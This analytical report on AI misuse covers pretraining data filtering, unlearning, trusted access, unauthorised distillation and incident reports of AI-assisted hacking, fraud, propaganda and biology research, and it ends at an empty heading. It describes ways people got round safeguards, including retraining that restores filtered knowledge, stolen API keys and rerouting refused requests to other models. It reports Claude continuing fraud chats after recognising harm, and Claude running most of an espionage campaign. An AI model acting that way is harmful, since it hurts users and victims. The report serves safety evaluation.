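The owner of the target network has some control over an attack's outcome, whichever model and framework the attacker uses. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, an AI defender based on Claude Opus 4.6 kept attackers out of all 15 machines in one scenario. In another, it reduced the number of machines attackers took over by 45% and tripled the time they needed. The networks were simulated and had a defender on duty from the start, which many small organisations don't have.

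## Judging limits on capability and access

A developer's loss of control over an open-weight model would matter much less if the model had no dangerous knowledge. Developers can try to ensure this by leaving dangerous material out of the training data or by deleting knowledge from a finished model. They can also restrict access to their strongest models, which leaves the capability intact but keeps it from most people.

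### Leaving dangerous material out of training

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test of data filtering. The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on different data. They trained one on the full, unfiltered data. For the most heavily filtered model, they dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training. For another version, they used a small classifier to keep some of the harmless documents in the final phase. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

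The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge. To test for dangerous knowledge, the researchers used the biology questions from WMDP, but first removed those that other models could answer from the options alone. On the full set, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. When the models had to rate each possible answer separately, the filtered ones did no better than chance.

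Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps of further training. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of related biology text. Retraining them on ordinary Wikipedia articles did not restore the missing knowledge either, so a company that customises a filtered model is unlikely to restore it by accident, whereas customising a model can accidentally undo its refusal training.

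However, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that a run of ten thousand steps costs less than $100, and they treat it as roughly enough to recover what filtering took away. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run 100 steps can run thousands more at little extra cost. They think finding good text to train on is harder. Making the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000, and text about real weapons might take even more expertise to assemble. That difficulty would probably stop most novices from retraining a model themselves, but, as with refusals, one capable group could publish an altered copy for everyone.

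Filtering also fails if the user supplies the missing material. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when they could read the relevant summary. An agent with web search could find such papers itself, so an evaluator who tests a filtered model without a search tool will underestimate what an agent with one can do. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a model adds little here because the user could have run the same search. This is only partly convincing, since a novice may not know which paper to look for or how to apply it.

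Circuit breaking, a further safeguard, trains a finished model so that its internal processing goes wrong on dangerous topics. In the study, it stopped filtered models from using the text they were given. But no combination of safeguards tested held up against retraining the model and then giving it the text.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as writing abusive text. If they are right, filtering should help most against misuse that needs specialised weapons knowledge and hardly at all against phishing, which doesn't depend on any dangerous fact that could be filtered out.

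### Does filtering work better on larger models?

Later studies suggest that filtering removes more capability from larger models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and hid individual tokens about it while training models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. Dropping whole documents was far less effective, with an equivalent figure of about 1/30.

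Someone with the weights can retrain the model on medical text to undo the filter, without starting from scratch, so the 7,000-fold figure doesn't measure how hard the filter is to undo. Against this kind of retraining, filtering was about ten times as robust as a leading method of deleting knowledge after training.

Maiwald and colleagues found a similar pattern in protein language models, which learn from protein sequences instead of prose. Models trained on unfiltered data got better at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins as they grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Models trained without viral proteins made only 36% of that improvement (95% confidence interval 13% to 60%), though they made 99% of the improvement on other proteins. Retraining on the missing sequences almost fully restored the lost performance. The computing cost rose with model size but never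 exceeded $80. A shortage of training text might protect a language model, but protein models get little such protection because most of the relevant sequences are public.

Developers may be able to make filtered knowledge even more expensive to restore. Working with medical text in *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered the data and also actively suppressed the unwanted knowledge during training. Undoing this in a one-billion-parameter model took over 20 times as much retraining text as undoing filtering alone. If the same factor applied to the *Deep Ignorance* models, which nobody has shown, the computing cost would rise from under $100 to perhaps $2,000. That would put off someone acting on impulse, but it is well within the $30,000 that Clymer and colleagues allow a novice.

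### Deleting knowledge from a finished model

Before training begins, a developer has to decide what data to filter out. Unlearning would let a developer wait until a test finds a dangerous capability and then remove it, but the methods available so far don't do this reliably.

Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, tested a range of capability-removal methods at the AI company Reflection. They used harmless stand-ins, mainly geography, film directors and the programming language Perl, on models with 67 million to 8 billion parameters. A successful method had to remove the target capability, withstand attempts to restore it, and leave neighbouring skills intact. None met all three requirements.

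Facts often survived in a form that direct questions didn't reveal. Two models trained to hide geography refused all 159 test questions. When Proud and Fram offered them candidate answers from a weaker model, the models picked the right one 90.8% of the time if it was on the list, compared with 96.2% for the original model. But the weaker model's most common answer did slightly better across all 159 questions, which weakens this result. Edits meant to delete the facts themselves provide stronger evidence. After the deepest edits, the models did much worse on one test of recall but still recognised every correct answer on another, and the edits damaged other abilities too much.

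When removing a model's ability to write Perl, it was hard to know when to stop. In one run that edited the whole model, the share of Perl problems the model solved fell from 45.5% to 11.4% in six training steps. Three of five later runs of this kind damaged the model's ability in Bash, another programming language, before they had removed enough of its Perl ability. Editing a single layer stayed within the limits on damage in all five runs, but every one of those models regained at least half of its lost Perl ability after training on only eight examples.

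Some abilities that training seemed to remove may also return before release, because developers often publish a model with less precise numbers than they trained it with, and the rounding can erase small changes. In two early tests, the drop in the targeted ability was 2.3 to 7.2 times smaller in the saved, rounded copies than in the copies in training. A developer that tested only the training copy could publish a model that kept most of the ability the developer had tried to remove. Rounding can also hide how well an attacker's retraining worked, so evaluators need to test the exact version that people will run.

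Proud and Fram conclude that unlearning "cannot carry an open-weight safety case on its own today". This seems right for the methods they tried, although they used small models and some of their experiments were inconclusive. Perl and Bash are closely related, and some dangerous skills may be easier to separate than they are. But knowledge about dangerous viruses overlaps heavily with vaccine research, so the real task could equally be harder. A developer could still use unlearning alongside filtering, as in *Deep Ignorance*, but should not lower its estimate of the model's capability much based on unlearning alone.

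### Restricting who gets the strongest models

A developer that can't safely remove a capability can withhold the model, release it in stages, or limit access to people whose identity and purpose it has checked. In 2026 Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview and its successor, Mythos 5, from the public. The strongest model it offered everyone was Claude Fable, which has extra safeguards against hacking.

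Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos between December 2025 and August 2026, while criminals and spies misused the company's other models. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because Anthropic launched both models partway through the period, far fewer people could use Mythos, and a provider can count only the misuse it notices.

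Anthropic now argues that trusted access is the only safe option for advanced biology, after cases in which its classifiers couldn't tell legitimate research from harmful work. It says other developers have taken similar steps. OpenAI applies a similar idea to computer security by refusing more requests from higher-risk accounts. GPT-6 Astra stays available to most customers, while Anthropic's approach with Mythos gives stronger protection but excludes many more legitimate users.

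New training methods could make trusted access easier to provide. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, 2026) put sensitive knowledge into separate parts of a model, which the developer can switch off for most users. In models with up to 5 billion parameters, switching them off worked about as well as filtering the training data. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) likewise produces two versions of a model from one training run, though its tests used harmless stand-ins for sensitive knowledge, such as Spanish. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a simpler arrangement in which everyone gets a filtered model, but only trusted users can connect it to a library of sensitive documents. The model can apply knowledge from these documents without having been trained on it, a weakness of filtering that becomes useful here.

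Restricting access to trusted accounts doesn't help if the wrong person is using one. Anthropic describes resellers that use false identities and stolen login credentials to sell access to people it doesn't serve. The provider therefore has to check identity when someone opens an account and also watch for signs that someone else has started using it.

### How long the limits last

A restriction on a hosted model loses much of its value once an open-weight model can do the same things. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* tracks how far open-weight models lag behind hosted ones, and AISI and CAISI have also compared them. The CAISI figures below come from comparing the release date of GLM-5.2 with those of the hosted models it matched.

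| Source | Capability | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Overall | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall | 4 months |
| CAISI, on GLM-5.2 | Overall | About 6 months |
| CAISI, on GLM-5.2 | Computer security | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Computer security | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Computer security | 6 to 7 months |

These estimates don't show a clear trend, because they come from different tests and models. If a capability first appears in a hosted model today, a reasonable central guess is that an open-weight model will match it in half a year. That guess could easily be wrong after an unusually large advance. It also depends on companies continuing to publish the weights of their best models, which they could stop doing.

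It takes longer before people can run such a model at home. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the best models from up to a year earlier. If that still holds, people will be able to run a model as capable as a giant one such as Kimi K3 on consumer hardware within about a year, and hardware requirements will then no longer limit misuse of those capabilities.

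Falling costs weaken the limits more gradually. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, solving AISI's hardest cyber range, which typically cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra, would cost about $33 a year later. The rate varies a lot between tasks, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year. Even at the slowest of these rates, a safeguard that works because misuse is expensive needs frequent review.

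A temporary limit can still prevent a lot of harm, particularly if defenders use the time well. Suppose that general access to a new model would lead to ten more successful attacks a month, and that an equally capable open-weight model arrives after six months. Withholding the new model for those six months prevents 60 attacks, even if defenders fix nothing. If defenders with early access fix enough weaknesses that the open-weight model leads to only six more attacks a month, their fixes prevent another four a month after it arrives.

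Staged release suits computer security, where a company can repair software in days or weeks, provided the repairs reach users quickly. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates. It did this for six releases, at about $1,000 each. In biology, a six-month delay probably helps less, because developing a vaccine or equipping laboratories to detect a new disease often takes longer.

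### Unauthorised copying

Open-weight developers can also catch up by copying. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of a stronger one. This is a normal technique when the stronger model's owner agrees, but Anthropic says that seven Chinese companies have done it to Claude without permission, using networks of fraudulent accounts. It gives these totals for five of them:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
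|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Z.AI (Zhipu) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

The totals cover different periods, so they aren't directly comparable. DeepSeek's daily rate, for example, was about half of Alibaba's. Anthropic also competes with these companies, and outsiders can't check its attributions from the totals alone.

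Copying matters for misuse because the copy doesn't inherit the original model's safeguards. Anthropic says its own research shows that distillation can pass on dangerous biological and cyber capabilities even when the exchanges contain little about those subjects, but it gives no figures. If Anthropic is right, much of the danger comes from general reasoning, and restricting sensitive subjects would help less than the chemistry results of Kaunismaa and colleagues suggest. The difference may come from scale, since the distillation campaigns collected millions of exchanges.

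Z.AI's case is a rare direct observation of displacement. According to Anthropic, the company tried to copy Fable's hacking ability before releasing GLM-5.3, gave up because of the safeguards, and switched to an older Claude model and another American company's model, which its staff chose because they judged the safeguards to be weaker. Fable's safeguards therefore protected Fable but didn't stop Z.AI from collecting hacking data from other models.

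Anthropic saw no attempts to copy Mythos Preview or Mythos 5. If withholding a model also keeps other developers from training on its answers, a practice called distillation, they may take longer to catch up. Nobody seems to have measured how many months of work distillation saves, so the length of the delay is unclear. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 trails American models so clearly at hacking, but less computing power or less specialised training could also explain the gap.

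Copying also makes displacement harder to estimate. Anthropic says that Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days without telling the customers. If so, some people who thought they had switched to a Chinese model were still using Claude, and testing Moonshot's published weights would not show what those people received.

Anthropic now looks for groups of linked accounts, blocks suspected copying, and asks some customers to verify their identity. It also shows users a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full version, which makes the answers less useful for training other models. These measures are worth having, but the number of exchanges that got through shows how hard they are to enforce.

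### What the limits cost medicine, research and cyber defence

Data filtering does more harm when the material it removes is also needed for useful work. Rathi and Radford's filtered models kept their general biology knowledge but, as intended, scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, which shows how completely filtering can remove a field. A developer that filtered virology just as thoroughly would leave vaccine researchers with a much worse assistant. Useful and harmful work also overlap in the protein models of Maiwald and colleagues, because predicting the effects of viral mutations can help someone track a dangerous variant or design one.

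*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) tries to spare legitimate science by marking hazardous sentences during training instead of removing them, so that the model learns the material but also learns to refuse requests for it. This could suit a hosted model but seems less promising for an open-weight one, whose refusals are easy to remove.

Withholding open weights also has drawbacks. AISI points out that organisations can run open-weight models privately, adapt them, and rely on them not to change or disappear. A hospital might prefer one because patient records never have to leave its own computers. The lower price of a model such as GLM-5.2 helps a small charity that wants to test its own network as much as it helps a criminal.

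Trusted access preserves more of the benefits, but mainly for people whom the provider can easily verify. A large bank or university can prove who it is and what it wants a model for, but an independent security researcher or a scientist in a country the provider doesn't serve may be unable to, even with good reasons. When Anthropic examined a month of activity connected to institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 research efforts and judged most to be ordinary civilian science. Blocking them all would therefore stop more legitimate research than dangerous work.

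Restricting access is easier to justify for a small set of skills that could cause mass casualties than for security work in general. Few people need those skills, and many who do already work in institutions that can vouch for them. Many more people find and fix software flaws as part of their everyday work, including volunteers who maintain widely used programs. A trusted access programme for cyber defence needs to let them qualify quickly, or the organisations with the fewest other defences will be the last to get help.

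## Reading incident reports for what helped the attacker

Trials and benchmarks measure what people and models can do under conditions that researchers chose. Incident reports describe what real spies, criminals and propagandists did with AI. AI companies publish them after banning the accounts involved, and security firms publish them after investigating attacks. They are the most direct evidence of misuse, but they usually explain how an attacker used AI and leave open how much the attack depended on it. A reader can get part of the way by asking the same questions of every case:

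- Did the model refuse, and did the person then give up or go elsewhere?
- Could a weaker model have done the work? If so, keeping the stronger model from this person would not have helped much.
- What tooling did the person bring, and did the provider control any of it?
- What stopped them? It may have been a ban, the victim's defences, a lack of readers, or nothing at all.

Incident reports are biased against refusal training. Someone who gives up after a refusal never becomes a case study, so the published cases mostly involve people whom refusals didn't stop. Publishing more of these cases wouldn't show what share of would-be attackers refusals deter.

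### Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts

Most reports cover a handful of cases, but *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It matches each account's activity to ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques, and gives the account a risk score from 0 to 100.

The share of accounts with medium or higher risk rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that AI is helping attackers run more sophisticated operations with less effort, though they acknowledge better detection may have contributed to the rise.

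If the true mix of attackers had stayed the same, Anthropic's chance of catching and documenting a riskier account, relative to a low-risk one, would have had to grow about 2.5-fold in six months to explain the whole rise. That is a large change, so some of the rise is probably real. But the 832 accounts are a subset of those Anthropic banned, chosen because investigators knew enough to classify their techniques. If different kinds of investigations began to produce detailed notes, that would distort the figures in the same way as a change in detection.

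Guru and colleagues also say that the number of attackers using AI is growing. The number may well be growing, but a rising share doesn't show that it is.

Attackers' skill was a poor predictor of risk. Technical sophistication had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score, and the number of techniques had one of 0.27 with the score, so each accounts for less than 8% of the variation. This fits the view that AI supplies some of the skill that attackers used to need. It doesn't show that unskilled attackers succeed as often as skilled ones, because an attack can score high without succeeding.

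The tasks people gave Claude were more informative. About 69% of the accounts used it to develop tools, mostly malicious software, and only 54 accounts used it to move through a network after breaking in. Those 54 scored 56.4 on average, compared with 46.8 for all accounts, and Guru and colleagues call this activity the strongest marker of a high-risk attacker. The result is at least partly circular, because their scoring gives the most weight to activities of this kind.

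Guru and colleagues expect scaffolding to become the main difference between more and less dangerous attackers. This seems to conflict with their finding that people who used only the chat window, only the programming interface or only agentic coding tools had statistically indistinguishable risk scores.

This is because how someone accesses a model is a poor guide to what they have built around it. One customer might connect an elaborate attack system to the API, while another uses Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to write a single script. The comparison also has limited statistical power, because 80% of the accounts used Claude Code and at most about 170 did not. Coding agents may still help attackers, since people choose the interface that suits their task, and someone who attacked through the chat window may not have needed an agent.

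The evidence for the scaffolding forecast is thin. Guru and colleagues rely mainly on one espionage campaign. It got the maximum score of 100 with 30 techniques, although several low-risk accounts used more. They didn't measure scaffolding across the 832 accounts, and ATT&CK has no categories for an AI agent that runs an attack by itself. The forecast is plausible, but controlled tests of agent tooling support it better than this study does.

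### Why the risk score can't divide up the harm

The misuse formula given earlier multiplies capability, willingness and scaffolding. Anthropic's score instead adds three components: how threatening the person is, how much the model contributed, and the observed or potential impact.

Guru and colleagues add the component scores rather than multiply them because a single zero would reduce the whole product to zero. In their example, an inexperienced user accidentally builds a working attack tool while experimenting. The user has no harmful intent, so multiplication would hide a case that investigators need to see. It would also hide someone who builds working malware on purpose but has no known victims yet.

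This makes sense for deciding whom to investigate, but it means that the points don't correspond to shares of harm. Suppose each component runs from 0 to 10. (These numbers are invented, and Anthropic's scale is different.)

| Account | Threat | Model's contribution | Impact | Sum | Sum without the model's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builds malware, no victims | 9 | 8 | 0 | 17 | 9 |
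| Robs a small company | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 10 |

The malware builder ranks higher than the thief, although only the thief has hurt anyone. Removing the model's contribution cuts the malware builder's score by almost half, but there was no harm to prevent. It cuts the thief's score by a third. Without AI, the thief might have done no harm, or might have done exactly the same harm through another way in.

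The score has no baseline for what people could have done without Claude, so it can't measure uplift either. Guru and colleagues say that their scores are "not predictions of whether an attack will be successful". The rise from 33% to 56% therefore can't be used in an estimate as a 70% increase in harm.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

The campaign that scored 100 is probably the best-known case of AI misuse. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-backed group had used Claude Code to try to break into about 30 organisations and succeeded in a few cases. According to MSSP Alert's *Google: Threat Groups Will Accelerate Their Use of AI in 2026*, AI did 80% to 90% of the work, and people stepped in at four to six important decisions in each attempt. Anthropic's full report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), says the group's members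 chose the targets. Claude then found weaknesses, broke in and extracted data.

Refusals didn't prevent the campaign, since Claude carried out most of it. Limits on Anthropic's own tools would have made little difference, because the attackers had connected Claude Code to freely available security-testing software on their own machine. Anthropic could still intervene because every request went through it, which would not have been the case if the group had been running an open-weight model.

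The 80% to 90% figure is the share of the work that AI did, not the share of the harm it caused. If the group was short of labour, and people still had to do the remaining 10% to 20% of each attempt, the same staff could make five to ten times as many attempts. If the group already had enough staff for every target it cared about, AI may have saved money without adding any victims. State-backed groups have more staff than most attackers, so AI could increase their attempts by much less than five to ten times.

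It is harder to say whether a weaker model would have been enough for the espionage campaign. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated a Chinese-speaking hacker who ran a DeepSeek model in an agent framework. The agent looked for targets and started attacks without human help, but the hacker manually carried out the attacks that had confirmed results. This weakly suggests that Claude's capability mattered in the espionage campaign, but the attackers and targets were different in the two cases, and open-weight models have since improved.

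Most of the roughly 30 attempts failed. The victims' defences, the model's mistakes and Anthropic's intervention could all have contributed, so attributing every failure to the ban would overstate the ban's effect.

### Hacking, fraud and propaganda in the September 2026 report

By September 2026, Anthropic was describing much smaller attackers who used similar methods. The table applies the four questions to five of Anthropic's cases. The answers about weaker models are judgements, except in the influenza case.

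| Case | Did refusals or filters work? | Could a weaker model have done it? | Tooling | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone political hacker | Not enough to prevent break-ins | Unclear | Public agent framework and own tools | Anthropic, after at least 14 break-ins |
| Fake dating apps | Hardly ever | Probably | Own apps and servers | A ban, after 25,000 people had chatted with the AI |
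| Pro-Russian radio propaganda | For the most extreme request | Probably | Reusable templates | An outside tip, then a ban |
| Avian influenza research | Yes, on stronger models | A weaker model did it | Mainly conversation | A ban, after several weeks |
| Toxin research | Largely not, by design | Unclear | Research software | Bans for using Claude from an unsupported region |

The political hacker, a French speaker, targeted 42 European parties, media outlets and related organisations, and got into at least 14. For about a month, the hacker worked entirely through access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. Each request appeared to Anthropic to come from a legitimate organisation, so identity checks at sign-up would not have helped.

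Anthropic relies on its investigators' judgement for evidence of what such attackers could have done without AI. They judged that campaigns like this one would have needed many skilled people only a year earlier. That seems reasonable, given how much one person did, but Anthropic had no comparison group and didn't quantify the judgement.

The cases also complicate the prediction about scaffolding. Anthropic says that a person directed every step in several of the most serious compromises. It treats autonomy and severity separately, because automation makes attacks faster and cheaper, while the damage depends on many other things. This supports counting scaffolding mainly as volume uplift, unless there is evidence that it also made each attack more damaging.

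Access limits worked in one case. A Russian-speaking criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, but none succeeded. The effort suggests that criminals expect a stronger model to help them, even when they already have capable ones. Withholding the new model didn't end the attacks, because the attacker used stolen keys to continue other intrusion attempts with models that were already available.

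#### When the harm isn't in the conversation

The fraud case shows how scaffolding can create harm that no single exchange reveals. A Chinese company ran more than 20 dating apps and told customers that everyone on them was human, but about three-quarters of the profiles were AI personas. Claude's instructions looked like those for an ordinary role-play app, and it stayed in character in nearly every conversation that investigators sampled. In a few, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning, for example when a user mentioned a serious illness, but continued anyway. Better refusal training might have caught those conversations, but the rest contained much less evidence of harm.

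Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages for the apps in two weeks. If a person can write one message a minute, that is two weeks of full-time work for about 490 people. Fraudsters do hire people for this kind of work, so without Claude the company behind the apps could have hired more people or run a smaller fraud. A weaker model would probably also have been good enough. The company already used a small model from another provider to suggest replies for the real people it had hired to make the apps convincing.

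In the propaganda case, a Russian speaker in the Central African Republic used Claude to produce material for a radio station. The operator asked Claude to name real people as militants, apparently to get security forces to act against them. Claude refused, and the operator then attributed the claims to anonymous sources.

That refusal may have protected someone, but it withheld very little help, because anyone can type a name into a script. Any protection depended on the operator not bothering to do so. A refusal matters more when the person can't easily do the task without the model.

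### Where biology filters held and where they could not judge intent

Anthropic also published five cases of biological research that it considered potentially dangerous. It doesn't claim that the scientists meant harm. All five are hard to classify because the same research can help people prepare for a disease or make one worse.

One researcher spent several weeks using Claude to plan work on how avian influenza adapts to mammals. Anthropic's classifiers block this kind of work on its stronger models, and the researcher used only models from its weakest class. The company estimates that these models gave mostly clerical help with study design and data analysis, and much less help than a stronger model would have given.

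The filter therefore worked like a capability limit. It left the researcher with a less useful assistant but didn't end the project. This is displacement, as in the earlier worked example, so an estimate should credit the filter only with the difference in help between the strong and weak models. Even this assumes that the researcher wasn't also using another company's stronger model, which Anthropic could not have known.

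Another case shows why that assumption matters. A platform gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. A classifier blocked every exchange about a grant application for research that could make a virus more dangerous. The platform's developer then set it up to send a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator was back within days, and the research continued.

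The classifiers worked in both cases, and a record of blocked requests would show the same success in each. But they probably did much less to stop the platform's customers than to stop the influenza researcher. How much less depends on how good the competitor's model was, which Anthropic doesn't say.

Two researchers used Claude in projects to design or modify toxins, largely with stated medical aims. Toxins do have medical uses, such as botulinum toxin for migraines. The classifiers let most of this work through by design, because Anthropic built them to stop novices from making known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. One researcher asked Claude to keep the substances vague in progress reports, which could suggest something to hide or ordinary secrecy about unpublished work.

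A more accurate classifier wouldn't settle the question, because the text doesn't show the researcher's purpose. These cases are therefore poor evidence that the filters failed, and no evidence that they prevented harm, since nobody has established that there was any to prevent. Cases like these are why Anthropic favours trusted access for advanced biology.

Anthropic banned the accounts for breaking a rule about where people may use Claude. A researcher doing the same work from a supported country would not have broken it. In an estimate of how much each safeguard reduces misuse, the bans belong under access controls, and they provide little evidence about how well biological safeguards work.

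### What Google and OpenAI found

Google can see a wider range of cyberattacks than a company that sees only its own chatbot's users, because its security teams also investigate break-ins for victims. Those investigations can uncover attacks that used another company's model or no hosted model.

Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in November, describes what its analysts believe is the first cyberattack that AI ran from beginning to end. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that the AI system watched for security fixes to widely used software, worked out which flaws the fixes repaired, and attacked systems that had not yet installed them. Data on the attackers' server suggested that they had targeted French media, entertainment and education websites.

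Only two months earlier, Google had seen no fully autonomous attacks on real targets, according to SiliconANGLE. Anthropic was already describing operations that ran for hours or days with little human input. The companies may have seen different attackers, but they also defined autonomy differently. People still chose the targets and reviewed the results in the operations that Anthropic called autonomous. The date of the "first" autonomous attack therefore depends on the definition and on who was looking, as well as on what AI could do.

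The attackers in Google's case combined leading commercial models with models that they ran themselves. Refusals and bans could affect only the steps that used the commercial models. Without knowing which model did which step, we can't tell whether a refusal would have stopped the attack or just moved one more step to a local model. The scaffolding was essential because the attackers wanted to connect the steps without a person. The resulting system was fast but left obvious traces for investigators.

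The volume of AI-assisted attacks can suggest more harm than they cause. After developers fixed two flaws in PHP, a common web programming language, on 21 October, hundreds of supposed attack programs appeared within days, but most didn't work. Otto also reports that attackers exploited 22 previously unknown flaws in August 2026. Earlier that year the figure was 11 a month, and in 2025 it averaged eight a month. The count of exploited flaws is a better sign of rising harm because it includes only flaws that attackers used. But it covers attacks with and without AI, and August may have been an unusual month.

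Some of the reported cases involved no harm. SiliconANGLE describes an alleged Chinese espionage group that used Gemini, Google's model, to design an automated attack system. Gemini did not refuse to help, but the group never got the system working. By contrast, CyberInsider reports that a criminal built and launched a large operation to steal login details in less than six hours. A list that counted each of these as one incident of AI misuse would be almost useless for estimating harm.

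#### Influence operations that barely needed AI

OpenAI's latest report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026), covers two influence campaigns. A Russian group ran a fake research centre in Latin America, and an Iranian group placed nearly 100 articles under the names of seven invented journalists.

AI played a fairly modest role. NPR reports in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) that the Russians seem to have used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors. Much of the research centre's published work came from local employees who apparently didn't know whom they were working for. In *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, Antoniuk (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying the campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age".

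Yet OpenAI gave the Russian campaign the highest impact rating of any campaign it had disrupted, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). It was rated Category Five on the six-category Breakout Scale, which measures how far an operation spreads.

Anthropic's September report describes a French advertising agency that used Claude to publish at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on some 70 fake news sites, with hundreds of fake social media accounts to promote them. Hardly any real people seem to have engaged with most of the articles, and Anthropic put the operation in Category Two.

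| Operation | What AI did | Impact rating |
|---|---|---|
| Russian research centre (OpenAI) | Mostly internal reports, with some fake documents and audio scripts | Category Five |
| French network of fake news sites (Anthropic) | Wrote or rewrote the articles | Category Two |

The operation that relied more on AI had much less reach. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, but Anthropic found a similar pattern across its influence cases. Most of the content drew little or no genuine interest, and the widest reach came through state media. The main obstacle was getting an audience, which a model can't easily provide, so refusing to write the articles would have prevented less harm than you might expect from the number of articles.

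AI probably made some difference to the Russian campaign. Some of the fake leaked documents and audio scripts that ChatGPT helped to create circulated online, and at least some of the campaign's false claims led to official denials. But people have long forged documents without AI, so even here the uplift may have been mostly in speed.

### What companies can't see and choose not to publish

A company's reports describe misuse it noticed on its own systems, but OpenAI has found clear signs that attackers move between providers. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes users who asked ChatGPT how to automate more of their work with DeepSeek. OpenAI also linked the people behind an influence operation it had disrupted the year before to one that Anthropic had exposed. It made this connection only because Anthropic had published its findings.

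Adding up different companies' cases may therefore count one group twice. A company that bans an attacker may also think the operation has ended when the attacker has moved elsewhere. Misuse of open-weight models on private computers is the least visible. If better safeguards pushed more attackers towards those models, providers would record less misuse even if the total had not changed.

Companies also often can't see the harm that results. Anthropic says it can't follow an influence operation once the content leaves its platform, so it then relies on public information and other companies. OpenAI judged that public posts by a fake news organisation called Focus Lens News had little reach, but it had too little evidence to assess the covert side of the operation. An estimate shouldn't count harm as zero just because evidence of it is missing.

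Companies then choose which of the cases they know about to publish. Anthropic says its September cases are the most notable and novel, and are not typical of misuse. This selection can make one kind of misuse look more common than it is. Four of the seven operations listed in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) are covert influence campaigns, but this doesn't mean that such campaigns make up more than half of ChatGPT's misuse.

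The companies also have their own interests. Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), which announced the November findings, also promotes a Google security product. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) treats a Chinese campaign against American data centres as significant, though there was no evidence that it spread meaningfully. OpenAI depends on those data centres, and related accounts were probably spreading false claims about OpenAI. These interests are a reason to check whether a striking case comes with evidence of actual damage. They don't make the findings false, and the companies may be right about the danger.

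Commercial interests can also lead companies to publish too little. A company that describes how people got past its safeguards embarrasses itself and may teach others how to do it. Anthropic says that, to its knowledge, no other private company had shared evidence of potential biological weapons misuse on its platform. Other companies may have had no such cases, not found them, or decided not to discuss them. Comparing companies by the number of published cases would therefore penalise the one that disclosed the most.

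The hardest thing to learn from any of these reports is what would have happened without AI. John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, told ITPro that "we can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity". If he is right, knowing that an attacker used AI is now about as informative as knowing that they used a search engine, and there are few attackers without AI to compare them with.

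Providers could answer part of this question by using their records of an incident. A company could give the attacker's requests to an older model and to the best open-weight model of the time, with refusals removed, and have experts compare the answers. If the weaker models did about as well, the attacker probably gained little from the stronger one. The test would be harder for an agent attack, because the company would need to rebuild the target network and the attacker's tools. It also would not show whether the attacker would have bothered to switch to a weaker model. None of the companies appears to have published such a comparison.

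## Choosing which safeguards to put first

Developers, regulators and funders have to choose among safeguards now, without many of the measurements they would want. A safeguard that stops one kind of person can be useless against another, so a sensible ranking starts with who might misuse the AI and what harm they might cause.

### A procedure for ranking safeguards

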